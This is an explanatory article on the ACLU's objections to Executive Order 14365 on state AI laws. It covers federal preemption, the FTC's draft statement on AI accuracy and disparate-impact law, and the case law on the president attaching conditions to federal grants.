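# The ACLU's opposition to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

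## What the order does and what the ACLU said about it

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court and to put some federal grants at risk for states that keep those laws. The government published it in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the order dangerous and unconstitutional on the day Trump signed it.

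The ACLU, a non-profit founded in 1920, defends constitutional rights in the United States, mainly through lawsuits and lobbying, and has state affiliates. Its objections to AI policy centre on discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at a school.

The dispute arose because states had passed AI laws while Congress had passed no general one. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from using an automated system. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write and publish safety protocols.

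### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict. Preemption therefore requires a federal law, either a statute or a rule that an agency has made under authority from Congress. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. Courts find implied preemption when nobody can obey both laws at once, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do (lawyers call both of these conflict preemption), or when federal regulation of the subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

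An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explained that a president generally cannot preempt state law alone, and that this order does not purport to. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, an early summary for the legal site Lawfare, inaccurately described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules. The order left every state AI law as valid as before, but changed how federal agencies meant to treat the states that had them.

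### What agencies have to do

The administration measures state laws against a one-sentence policy in Section 2 of the order, which commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order does not define "minimally burdensome".

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to establish an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy. To win in court, the task force must show a legal defect beyond inconsistency with the policy. The order names two such defects, unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, and also allows challenges to laws the attorney general considers unlawful for any other reason. Bullock doubted that the preemption argument would achieve much, since there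 was little federal AI regulation and the affected companies could already have sued on that ground themselves.

Most of the rest of the order depends on a list of state AI laws. Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying the "onerous" laws and those suitable for referral to the task force. The list must at least include laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

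States with listed laws can lose federal money. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD) in 2021 to pay states to extend high-speed internet. Section 5(a) gave the Commerce Department the same 90 days to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after a state pays to build networks. Bullock put those funds at more than $21 billion. Section 5(b), which has no deadline, requires every agency to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if the state already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

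Bullock thought section 5 had the most potential of any provision to affect state legislation, but that its effect would vary by state. Small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, so the threat of losing it is stronger there than in California and New York, which can afford to go without it and keep enforcing their laws. The White House was most eager to stop those two states' plans to regulate AI.

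Sections 6 and 7 assign tasks to two independent regulators. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on how its statute's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI models, and to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is a form of conflict preemption. If a state forces a company to make its model's answers false, the company cannot obey the state without deceiving its customers. It is disputed whether any state law does this.

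Only the Justice Department kept to the timetable. It set up the task force on 9 January 2026 and in April joined a company's suit against Colorado. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the Commerce Department had not announced its list or its grant notice and that the FTC had not issued a statement. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that nothing had changed by 22 June and that the FCC was "in limbo" because its 90 days could not start without the list. In July the FTC (2026) sought public comment on a proposed statement that used Colorado's law as its example. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the Commerce agency that runs BEAD postponed its March guidance to read the comments it had received. In September the agency told states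 not to expect more guidance right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

Section 8, the only part of the order that aims at actual preemption, told the president's special adviser for AI and crypto (David Sacks at the time) and the president's science adviser to recommend that Congress pass a statute preempting conflicting state AI laws. They were told not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure (except for generally applicable permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". In March 2026 the White House published four pages of recommendations, which Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

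The child-safety exemption attracted much attention, but Bullock noticed that it binds only the people who drafted the proposal to Congress. Nothing in sections 3 or 5 stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators replied that officials would use their discretion to leave such laws alone. They may be right, but "child safety" is a loose enough label that states could apply it to many of the laws the White House dislikes.

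### The administration's reasons

In section 1, Trump gives three reasons for the order. He says that companies, particularly start-ups, would struggle to comply with fifty different regulatory regimes. He also says that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models, though his only example is Colorado's law, and that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. Competition with China underlies all three reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump has argued it is too risky to let states add their own rules when the industry is spending trillions of dollars. A draft leaked in November also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation, but the signed version omits both passages.

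The complaint about borders is a legal argument, but not a strong one. Courts have long held that Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce also limits what states may do to that commerce when Congress has not acted (the "dormant" commerce clause). But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Bullock reads the majority opinion to mean that a state law generally survives unless it purposely favours local businesses over outsiders. The best-known state AI laws treat out-of-state developers no worse than local ones.

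Advocates of the commerce argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which *Ross* did not overrule. Under *Pike*, a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. But the law in *Pike* required Arizona cantaloupes to be packed in Arizona to benefit the state's growers, and the justices carefully distinguished it from safety legislation. To defeat an AI safety law on this ground, the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the legislature was wrong about the law's benefits, a question judges usually leave to legislatures.

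The patchwork argument does not depend on any of this, because it is a case for a policy. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, made the argument about as well as anyone has in his September 2025 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025).

Thierer makes an economic argument that barriers between states cost more in AI than in, say, hairdressing, because AI systems become more useful as more people use them and cheaper to provide at scale. He also argues that a patchwork of state laws protects incumbents, because compliance is largely a fixed cost and small companies can't afford lawyers to follow every statehouse as large ones can.

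He then argues that the large states with the strictest rules end up governing the others. Legislators had more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. A firm that sells nationally will build to the strictest rule in any large market. A state that wants to try a lighter approach can't test it if every product on sale there already follows California's rules, which weakens the usual defence of state regulation, that states are laboratories each trying its own approach. Even states that agree on the aim define "high risk" or "consequential decision" differently in their bills, and some differ on what counts as artificial intelligence.

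Thierer could also point to Democratic governors for support. Jared Polis of Colorado had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's, and had endorsed a federal moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York had voiced similar worries. Thierer still wanted AI regulated, with federal bodies overseeing frontier models and states keeping their generally applicable laws and their authority over the use of AI in policing, schools and elections.

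This is a serious argument, but the figure of 1,000 is weaker evidence than it seems, because pending bills impose no compliance costs and most of them die. The complaint that companies face fifty regimes is also in some tension with the complaint that California writes the rules for everyone, since a de facto national standard would at least be a single set of rules. The two complaints fit together best if different states are strictest on different points (Colorado on discrimination, California on disclosure), so that a national firm has to meet the strictest rule on each. That is a real cost, though much smaller than fifty times the cost of complying with one state's rules. Contradictory duties in two states would be worse, but Thierer's examples are of differing definitions, not incompatible requirements.

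The larger problem is that Thierer was addressing Congress, and his precedents, such as the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, are statutes. If Congress replaced state rules with a national one, companies would have one rule to follow. The order would have officials challenge state rules "until such a national standard exists", and wherever they succeeded before Congress acted, there would be no AI-specific rule. Someone could accept all of Thierer's reasons for a national standard and still object to removing state rules before one exists.

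### The ACLU's statement

Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the ACLU, wrote the organisation's response to the order. He had made much of the same argument in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which contained a similar threat to states' AI-related funding. In the ACLU's comment on the plan, Venzke objected that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress". The December statement argues that Congress had refused preemption twice and that the president was now trying to get it anyway.

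Congress first refused to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws to Trump's budget bill and tied it to federal broadband money. On 30 June the ACLU (2025) wrote to senators, urging them to strike the moratorium and warning that it would score their votes. It pointed out that the text covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, and so threatened existing state protections against discriminatory outcomes in housing, credit, education and employment.

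Many Republicans had their own objections. Some thought that their states already had valuable AI laws, Axios (2025) reported, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a weaker version, and then Blackburn abandoned the deal and offered the amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. It passed 99 to 1 on 1 July, in the course of what Inside Privacy describes as a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Trump signed the budget bill three days later without it. (The law firm Fisher Phillips describes what senators removed as a five-year pause, where Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) has ten years. The confusion probably comes from the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, which, as Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, notes,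 would have shortened the ban.)

The second attempt came in November, when Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, pressed for a preemption clause in the defence bill, which Congress reliably passes every year. They had New York and California in mind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On 25 November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). A week later Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the clause. "But we're still looking at other places," he added, in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump signed the order nine days later.

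Venzke had the history right, but the ACLU has since overstated it. In its June 2026 response to a draft House bill, it wrote that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption. Congress voted only the first time. The second time, party leaders saw that they lacked support and gave up before a vote.

The 99 votes need careful interpretation. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed and it was certain to fail, so his vote is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about state AI laws. Senators rejected a long ban on enforcing those laws with no federal rules to replace them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, said the same night that it would let senators "work together nationally to provide a new federal framework" on AI, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation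 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A senator who voted with the ACLU in July 2025 could consistently vote for a national standard later. For the dispute over the order, it is enough that the administration asked Congress for the power to displace state AI laws and Congress did not give it.

Venzke next claimed that states are the ones keeping AI safe and free of discrimination. In July, Venzke had named employment, education, health care and policing as the areas where state laws shield people from biased systems. The claim fairly describes who was legislating, but it is harder to assess whether those laws worked. Colorado had postponed its 2024 statute, the law at the centre of the fight, so it had not yet protected anyone.

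Thierer would answer that states can rely on the laws they already have. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which advised in 2024 that existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law applies to AI as it does elsewhere. Both sides agree that discrimination by software should be illegal. They disagree about whether companies should have to look for it beforehand, through audits and impact assessments, or answer for it afterwards. The argument for looking beforehand is that people rejected for a job by a program seldom learn that a program was involved, or why it rejected them, and so seldom sue. The objection is that every developer has to pay for the audits, including those whose systems harm nobody.

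Venzke agreed with the goal of winning the AI race with China but argued that AI people cannot rely on will not win it. Both this and the administration's view that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win are predictions. Neither the order nor Thierer's testimony includes a measurement of what state laws have cost American developers. Thierer cites Europe, where he blames heavy regulation for a weak digital economy, but the European Union's rules reach much further than anything in force in an American state in 2025. Signs that state laws were seriously harming the industry by December 2025 were hard to see. The order's own preamble cites "trillions of dollars of investments across the country", which companies made while the patchwork of state laws was growing, though they might have invested more without it.

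The remaining charge is that the threats to states' grants are unconstitutional. This depends on whether Congress or the president may set the terms of federal money, and the drafters seem to have anticipated the difficulty. Section 5(a) denies broadband funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and section 5(b) requires agencies to determine first whether they may attach such conditions.

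## Whether laws against algorithmic discrimination make AI less truthful

In the order, Trump complains that Colorado's law may "force AI models to produce false results", because developers will want to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. He names no model that has produced such results, but the worry is reasonable and predates AI.

American civil-rights law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, intended or not. Companies know how to avoid disparate treatment, but disparate impact is harder to avoid because nearly every rule for choosing people affects some groups more than others. The FTC's August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination"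 Claims*, in which the agency gave up bringing its own disparate-impact claims, contains the administration's fullest argument on this. The commission wrote that there is "only one reliable way" to be safe from such claims, which is to deliberately balance outcomes between groups.

The claim that these laws make AI less truthful has at least one good example. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than black ones and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. Unlike New Haven, which had to discard its results in public, a developer can adjust scores inside a model without customers seeing it.

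Software also makes the temptation stronger. An employer sued over an exam can try to prove that the exam measures something the job requires. A developer that sells one model to a thousand employers can hardly prove this for each of them, and the FTC reads Colorado's law as one that could make developers liable for what customers do with their products. The developer's cheapest protection might be to shrink the gaps between groups everywhere, including where the gaps were accurate.

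### The draft policy statement

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a legal theory based on this worry in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both commissioners voted to seek comment on the draft. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the reasoning in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

AI companies have led customers to believe that their systems are meant to give the best output they can. The commission quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Customers reasonably rely on that belief, so a company that steers a model towards some other goal without telling them may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. Hallucinations, the false statements that models make because the technology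 is imperfect, are not deceptive in themselves, since nobody designed them in. Trying to comply with a state law does not excuse deception. Federal law displaces a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers, because such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, in a phrase quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*.

The commission also says companies can avoid the problem by telling customers what a model is actually designed to do, provided that the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect. A line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

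### Speech and conduct

In a comment of 31 July, Jina John and Cody Venzke of the ACLU (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the draft. Their first argument concerns free speech. Developers decide what subjects a model should avoid, what tone it should take and which sources it may rely on. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT, for instance, prohibit gory responses and require it to answer factual questions from reliable sources. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' decisions about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects, and the ACLU argues that developers' decisions about a model's speech are the same kind of expression. On that view, an agency that punished "undisclosed ideological objectives" would be trying to correct the balance of private opinion, which the government may not do under *Moody*.

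*Moody* doesn't quite settle this for AI, because it concerned feeds of other people's posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wrote separately that choices a platform leaves to an AI tool might not get the same protection. But the rules that OpenAI's staff write for ChatGPT look much more like an editor's choices than decisions left to an AI tool do.

John and Venzke then argue that decisions about hiring, credit and housing are conduct. Their main precedent is *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), about a newspaper that ran job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The Supreme Court let Pittsburgh forbid this because discrimination in hiring is "illegal commercial activity". The case helps the ACLU because the newspaper lost even though the layout of its pages was clearly an editorial choice.

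One model can do both kinds of work, though. A recruiter can ask a chatbot to rank 200 résumés and then ask it for a joke about recruiters. The line between speech and conduct therefore has to depend on how the model is used. A court can draw that line fairly easily when it judges one hiring decision. It is harder for the developer, who trains a single model for both uses, because a change meant to narrow the gaps in résumé rankings could also alter what the model writes about other subjects. The administration's concern is strongest here, and the ACLU does not address it in its comment.

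The ACLU also argues that the FTC's complaint about restricting truthful speech is misplaced because discrimination is conduct. If so, a state may regulate a hiring tool, but the regulation could still make the tool's scores less accurate.

The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday* as an example of how courts treat such tools. Derek Mobley sued Workday after employers using its screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

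Mobley sued under federal law, which complicates the order's argument against Colorado's law. If disparate-impact liability pushes developers to falsify outputs, federal civil-rights statutes do too, and defeating Colorado's law would leave that pressure in place. The administration is aware of this problem, and the FTC cites a June 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department questions whether disparate-impact liability in employment is constitutional. But Congress wrote that liability into the employment statute in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it.

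### When correcting a hiring tool makes it less accurate

The ACLU argues that unregulated models are often inaccurate to begin with. Training data can contain too few examples of some groups, and people of colour are overrepresented in criminal records. John and Venzke also cite a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that favoured men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. They argue that civil-rights laws make outputs more accurate by requiring companies to look for such faults.

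Whether that is right depends on why a tool favours one group. Suppose a company has 100 jobs to fill, and 100 men and 100 women apply. Its screening tool selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 40% divided by 60%, or about 0.67. Since 1978, federal hiring guidelines have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact (the "four-fifths rule"), so the company has reason to worry. The FTC calls the four-fifths rule a "suspect" method, and it is certainly crude, because the ratio doesn't show why the gap exists.

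Suppose first that 50 of the men and 50 of the women could do the job well. The tool has picked all 50 capable men, 10 men who are not capable and only 40 of the capable women. That is 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 90% accuracy. Suppose too that all the mistakes come from the tool giving credit for something irrelevant, such as how many vacancies a person applies for. If the developer removes that signal, the tool selects the 50 capable men and the 50 capable women, which raises the ratio to 1 and accuracy to 100%. In this case the ACLU is right, and a law that makes the developer look for the fault makes the tool more truthful.

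Now suppose that 60 of the men and 40 of the women could do the job well, perhaps because more of the men who applied hold a licence that the work requires, and that the tool has selected exactly those people, so its accuracy is 100%. To select equal numbers, the company would have to reject 10 capable men and accept 10 women who cannot do the job, and accuracy would fall to 90%. To satisfy only the four-fifths rule, it would have to select 55 men and 45 women, which would produce 10 mistakes and 95% accuracy. This case helps the administration. If the developer hid the adjustment and still advertised a tool that finds the best candidates, the FTC would have a decent claim of deception.

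A developer usually can't tell which of these situations it is in, because it has to judge who could do the job well from records such as managers' ratings of past employees. If the managers underrated women, a test based on those ratings may show 60 capable men and 40 capable women when the true numbers are 50 and 50. A tool that reproduces the managers' judgement then scores 100% on the developer's test but is right only 90% of the time. When the developer corrects the tool, its test score drops to 90%, although it is now right about everybody. The developer could then report in good faith that making the tool fairer had lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points.

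Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* cites a 2019 study of a health-care algorithm that directed less money to Black patients. The algorithm predicted medical spending, which its users treated as a measure of medical need, so even accurate predictions of spending could be wrong about who was ill. LinkedIn's algorithm may have had the same fault if it accurately predicted who would pursue a job but not who should get one. Beaudet, in a comment for the Digital Chamber, a trade group, cites research in *Nature* in which a leading language model treated women as younger and less experienced and rated older men's applications as better.

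So the administration is wrong to treat a model's unadjusted output as the truthful one, but right that some adjustments would make a model worse. The law as written mostly doesn't require those adjustments. In a federal employment case, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. The employer then loses only if the other side shows that a less harmful alternative would have served as well. A tool that picked exactly the people who could do the job should pass that test. Since 1991 federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, which rules out the crudest way of getting to 55 and 45.

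The FTC replies that the defence protects hardly anyone in practice, and that cautious companies behave as if it did not exist. It relies on separate opinions by Supreme Court justices and on articles by critics of disparate-impact law. These sources give good reason to think companies are afraid, but they don't establish how often a developer has made an accurate model less accurate out of fear, which one would need to know before calling Colorado's law a threat to truth. The ACLU has not measured how often corrections remove error either, and its examples show only that such errors exist.

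### Whether the draft could override a state law

Even if a correction makes an AI tool somewhat less accurate, it deceives customers only if they expected something else. The ACLU argues that customers expect AI tools to obey the law, and cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 91% of UK adults said that AI systems should treat people fairly. This is weak evidence, because someone who wants equal outcomes and someone who wants the best-qualified applicant to be chosen would both agree with that statement.

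The better argument is commercial. An employer that uses discriminatory screening software may have to defend a lawsuit over it, so it would be odd for that employer to feel cheated on learning that the vendor had tried to keep the product legal. The employer might still want to know if complying with the law had made the product somewhat less accurate, but that is a reason for disclosure, which is compatible with the state law.

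On preemption, the ACLU relies on *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she won damages under Vermont law because the warning on the drug's label was too weak. The manufacturer argued that federal approval of the label preempted her claim. The Supreme Court disagreed because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. It called the impossibility of complying with both state and federal law "a demanding defense", and declined to defer to the drug regulator's bare assertion that state lawsuits obstructed its work.

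The parallel with *Wyeth* is closer than John and Venzke make it. The drug company could have obeyed both Vermont and the federal regulator by using a stronger label. An AI company could likewise obey both Colorado and the FTC by making a prominent disclosure, which the FTC's own draft describes. The commission's remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the commission might argue that the state law pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. A court would want evidence that a particular law does this, and under *Wyeth* the commission's assertion is not enough.

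The FTC's August statement makes its position even harder to defend. The commission wrote that Section 5 gives it no power to fight discrimination because the statute's wording is "the language of consumer protection, not antidiscrimination". It added that courts distrust an agency that discovers a sweeping new power in an old statute, especially one that would alter the balance between the federal government and the states. These arguments work about as well against using Section 5 to displace state discrimination laws. The commission could answer that it is only enforcing the ordinary ban on deception and that, under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it would then have to find a state law that requires deception.

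The draft could still do harm. Arnold & Porter warns that, if adopted, it would create enforcement risk for developers, businesses that build on their models, and customers that adapt them. Even a company that would beat the FTC in court may prefer to avoid an investigation, and could do so by quietly dropping its bias corrections.

### Where the ACLU agrees with the administration

The free-speech half of the comment puts the ACLU closer to the administration's position than its December statement suggested. John and Venzke argue that the First Amendment protects political speech made with AI, citing *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which federal judges ruled against California's and Hawaii's restrictions on political deepfakes. They also argue that a government can't make companies state their views on contested subjects, citing *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), about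 a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech.

The order also complains about states compelling disclosure, so ACLU and Justice Department lawyers could file rather similar briefs against some of these state technology laws. But the ACLU applies the rule to the federal government as well. It warns that the disclosures the FTC has in mind would raise the same constitutional problem, since the commission would have wide discretion to decide whether a company had disclosed its editorial choices prominently enough. The administration objects to disclosures that states require while drafting a policy that pushes companies to make federal ones.

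The ACLU also cites *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which an appeals court ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. But a company that wanted to avoid a bias assessment of its software would cite the same case. John and Venzke answer that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, raises no First Amendment concern. That seems right, because counting how many men and women a tool selects is very different from giving an opinion on what harms children. A law that made the developer of a general chatbot describe every way its answers might contribute to discrimination would come closer to violating the First Amendment.

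### What others told the commission

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) commented on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's. All are Democrats, whereas the 36 who wrote to Congress against preemption in November 2025 came from both parties. They dispute the premise that a model has a neutral output that a state can distort. Developers already shape outputs through their choice of data and through later training. They also block help with weapons of mass destruction even when the model has learned enough to give it, and nobody calls these practices deceptive.

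The attorneys general overstate their case when they write that none of these modifications reduces accuracy. The hiring tool that was right about all 200 applicants is a counterexample. Their examples also don't address the administration's point. In one, a company's software automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. That is disparate treatment, which the FTC says it also opposes.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) take a more radical view of accuracy in a joint comment. They accept that the term has a clear meaning for software that makes medical diagnoses, because someone can check the answers against labelled cases. They consider it less clear for judging job applications, and incoherent as a measure of a language model's overall behaviour. In the strict technical sense, an accurate language model matches the statistical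 patterns of the text it learned from, and that text may be false. Developers then train the model further on people's preferences between answers, which brings in human judgement. There is therefore no unaltered, truthful version of the model at any stage that the FTC could order a company to restore.

If that is correct, it is also a problem for the ACLU, which claims that civil-rights laws make outputs *more* accurate. Both can be right if the ACLU's claim is limited to tools that do a narrow job with an outcome someone can eventually check. The joint comment is also riskier for the states, because it argues that the FTC may not regulate the substance of AI outputs, even when the system is sold as a product. A vendor of hiring software could cite that argument against Colorado. The ACLU's distinction between speech and conduct keeps the argument from protecting discriminatory software,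 so the ACLU's comment is more useful to a state defending its law.

CyberScoop reported opposition to the draft from "all sides of the political spectrum". The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and by early December no one had reported that the commission had adopted, revised or withdrawn it.

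## Whether the president can withhold grants over state AI laws

Under a grant condition, a state's law stays in force, but the state loses federal grant money if it keeps the law. The ACLU argued that a president may not change the terms of states' grants unilaterally and after the fact. Its statement cites no cases, but many exist, and they support the objection to unilateral changes more strongly than the objection to changes made after the fact.

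### What Congress may attach to a grant

The Supreme Court's main cases on grant conditions are about statutes. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that accepting a federal grant obliged the state to treat them in the least restrictive setting. The Court compared a grant to a contract. A state can't knowingly accept terms it can't understand, so Congress must state its conditions clearly and may not surprise states with new ones after they accept. The residents lost because the statute's wording was too weak to bind Pennsylvania.

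*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) concerned a law that withheld 5% of highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. The justices said that a condition on federal funds must relate to the purpose of the federal program. They found that this condition related to road safety, because young people were driving to states with a lower drinking age. They also thought the sum was too small to coerce a state.

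The Court did find compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, to many more adults or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. That money came to over 10% of an average state's budget. Seven justices ruled against the threat. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head" and said states could not have foreseen such a change when they joined the original program.

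All three cases limit Congress, which could probably satisfy them by enacting something like section 5 of the order for future grants. Congress could state plainly which AI laws would cost a state money, the sums would be small compared with Medicaid funding, and the justices accepted a fairly loose connection between the condition and the grant in *Dole*. The ACLU's better argument is that the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so a president who invents a condition is using another branch's power, even if the condition is clear and mild.

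### What courts have told presidents

In January 2017 Trump ordered officials to make "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that a president could not do this without authority from Congress. It noted that Congress had considered and rejected bills that would have done the same thing.

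The AI order is weaker still on that point, because the moratorium that senators removed in July 2025 used the same broadband program. Bullock notes that the moratorium's final drafts put BEAD money at risk only in states that chose to accept a share of $500 million in new funds. The order does not give states that choice.

Presidents have sometimes won court cases over grant conditions. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department attached immigration conditions to policing grants. Several appeals courts rejected the conditions, but the Second Circuit upheld them in *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020) because it thought the grant statute gave the attorney general enough authority. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. The judges disagreed about how to read the statute, but both sides assumed that the department needed statutory authority to impose the conditions.

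In 2025 the Department of Transportation told states they had to help enforce immigration law to receive transport money. A federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the condition that June. In the ruling, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge found no "plausible connection" between immigration enforcement and the department's purposes. The same court permanently blocked the condition in November. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the Justice Department filed a notice of appeal in January 2026 but did not pursue the appeal. The ruling binds the department, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision, so ENR overstates the result by calling it "settled law".

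The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled on similar conditions in August 2026, in *County of King v. Turner*. The transport and housing departments had added terms to grants they had already awarded, at least conditionally, to 31 cities, counties and local agencies. One term barred recipients from using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology". Judge McKeown (2026) wrote for the court that agencies can't impose such conditions without authority from Congress, and then examined the statutes for that authority.

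The housing department relied on a clause that lets it set terms for running its homelessness program in "an effective and efficient manner". McKeown read the clause alongside the seven specific duties listed before it, such as monitoring projects and accounting for matching funds. She concluded that it covers terms that help the program work, not the president's views on other subjects. But the court let the departments require funded programs to obey federal anti-discrimination law, because Congress had authorised that.

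The ruling is preliminary, and Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented from most of it, arguing that the executive branch had properly used its authority over grants. Still, under the majority's approach, an agency that wanted to penalise a state for its AI law would have to point to the words in the grant statute that allow the penalty.

### The administration's reply

The administration's best answer is that Trump has not told anyone to break the law. Both threats in section 5 include legal caveats, and section 9 requires officials to carry out the whole order consistently with applicable law.

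It is too soon for the ACLU to call section 5(b) of the order, which covers discretionary grants, unconstitutional. In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court let agencies keep planning mass layoffs under another executive order. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who often votes against the administration, agreed because that order told agencies to follow the law and no actual plan was before the Court. A judge reviewing section 5(b) would likewise find only an instruction to do legal research. That could change if an agency attaches an unlawful condition to a grant.

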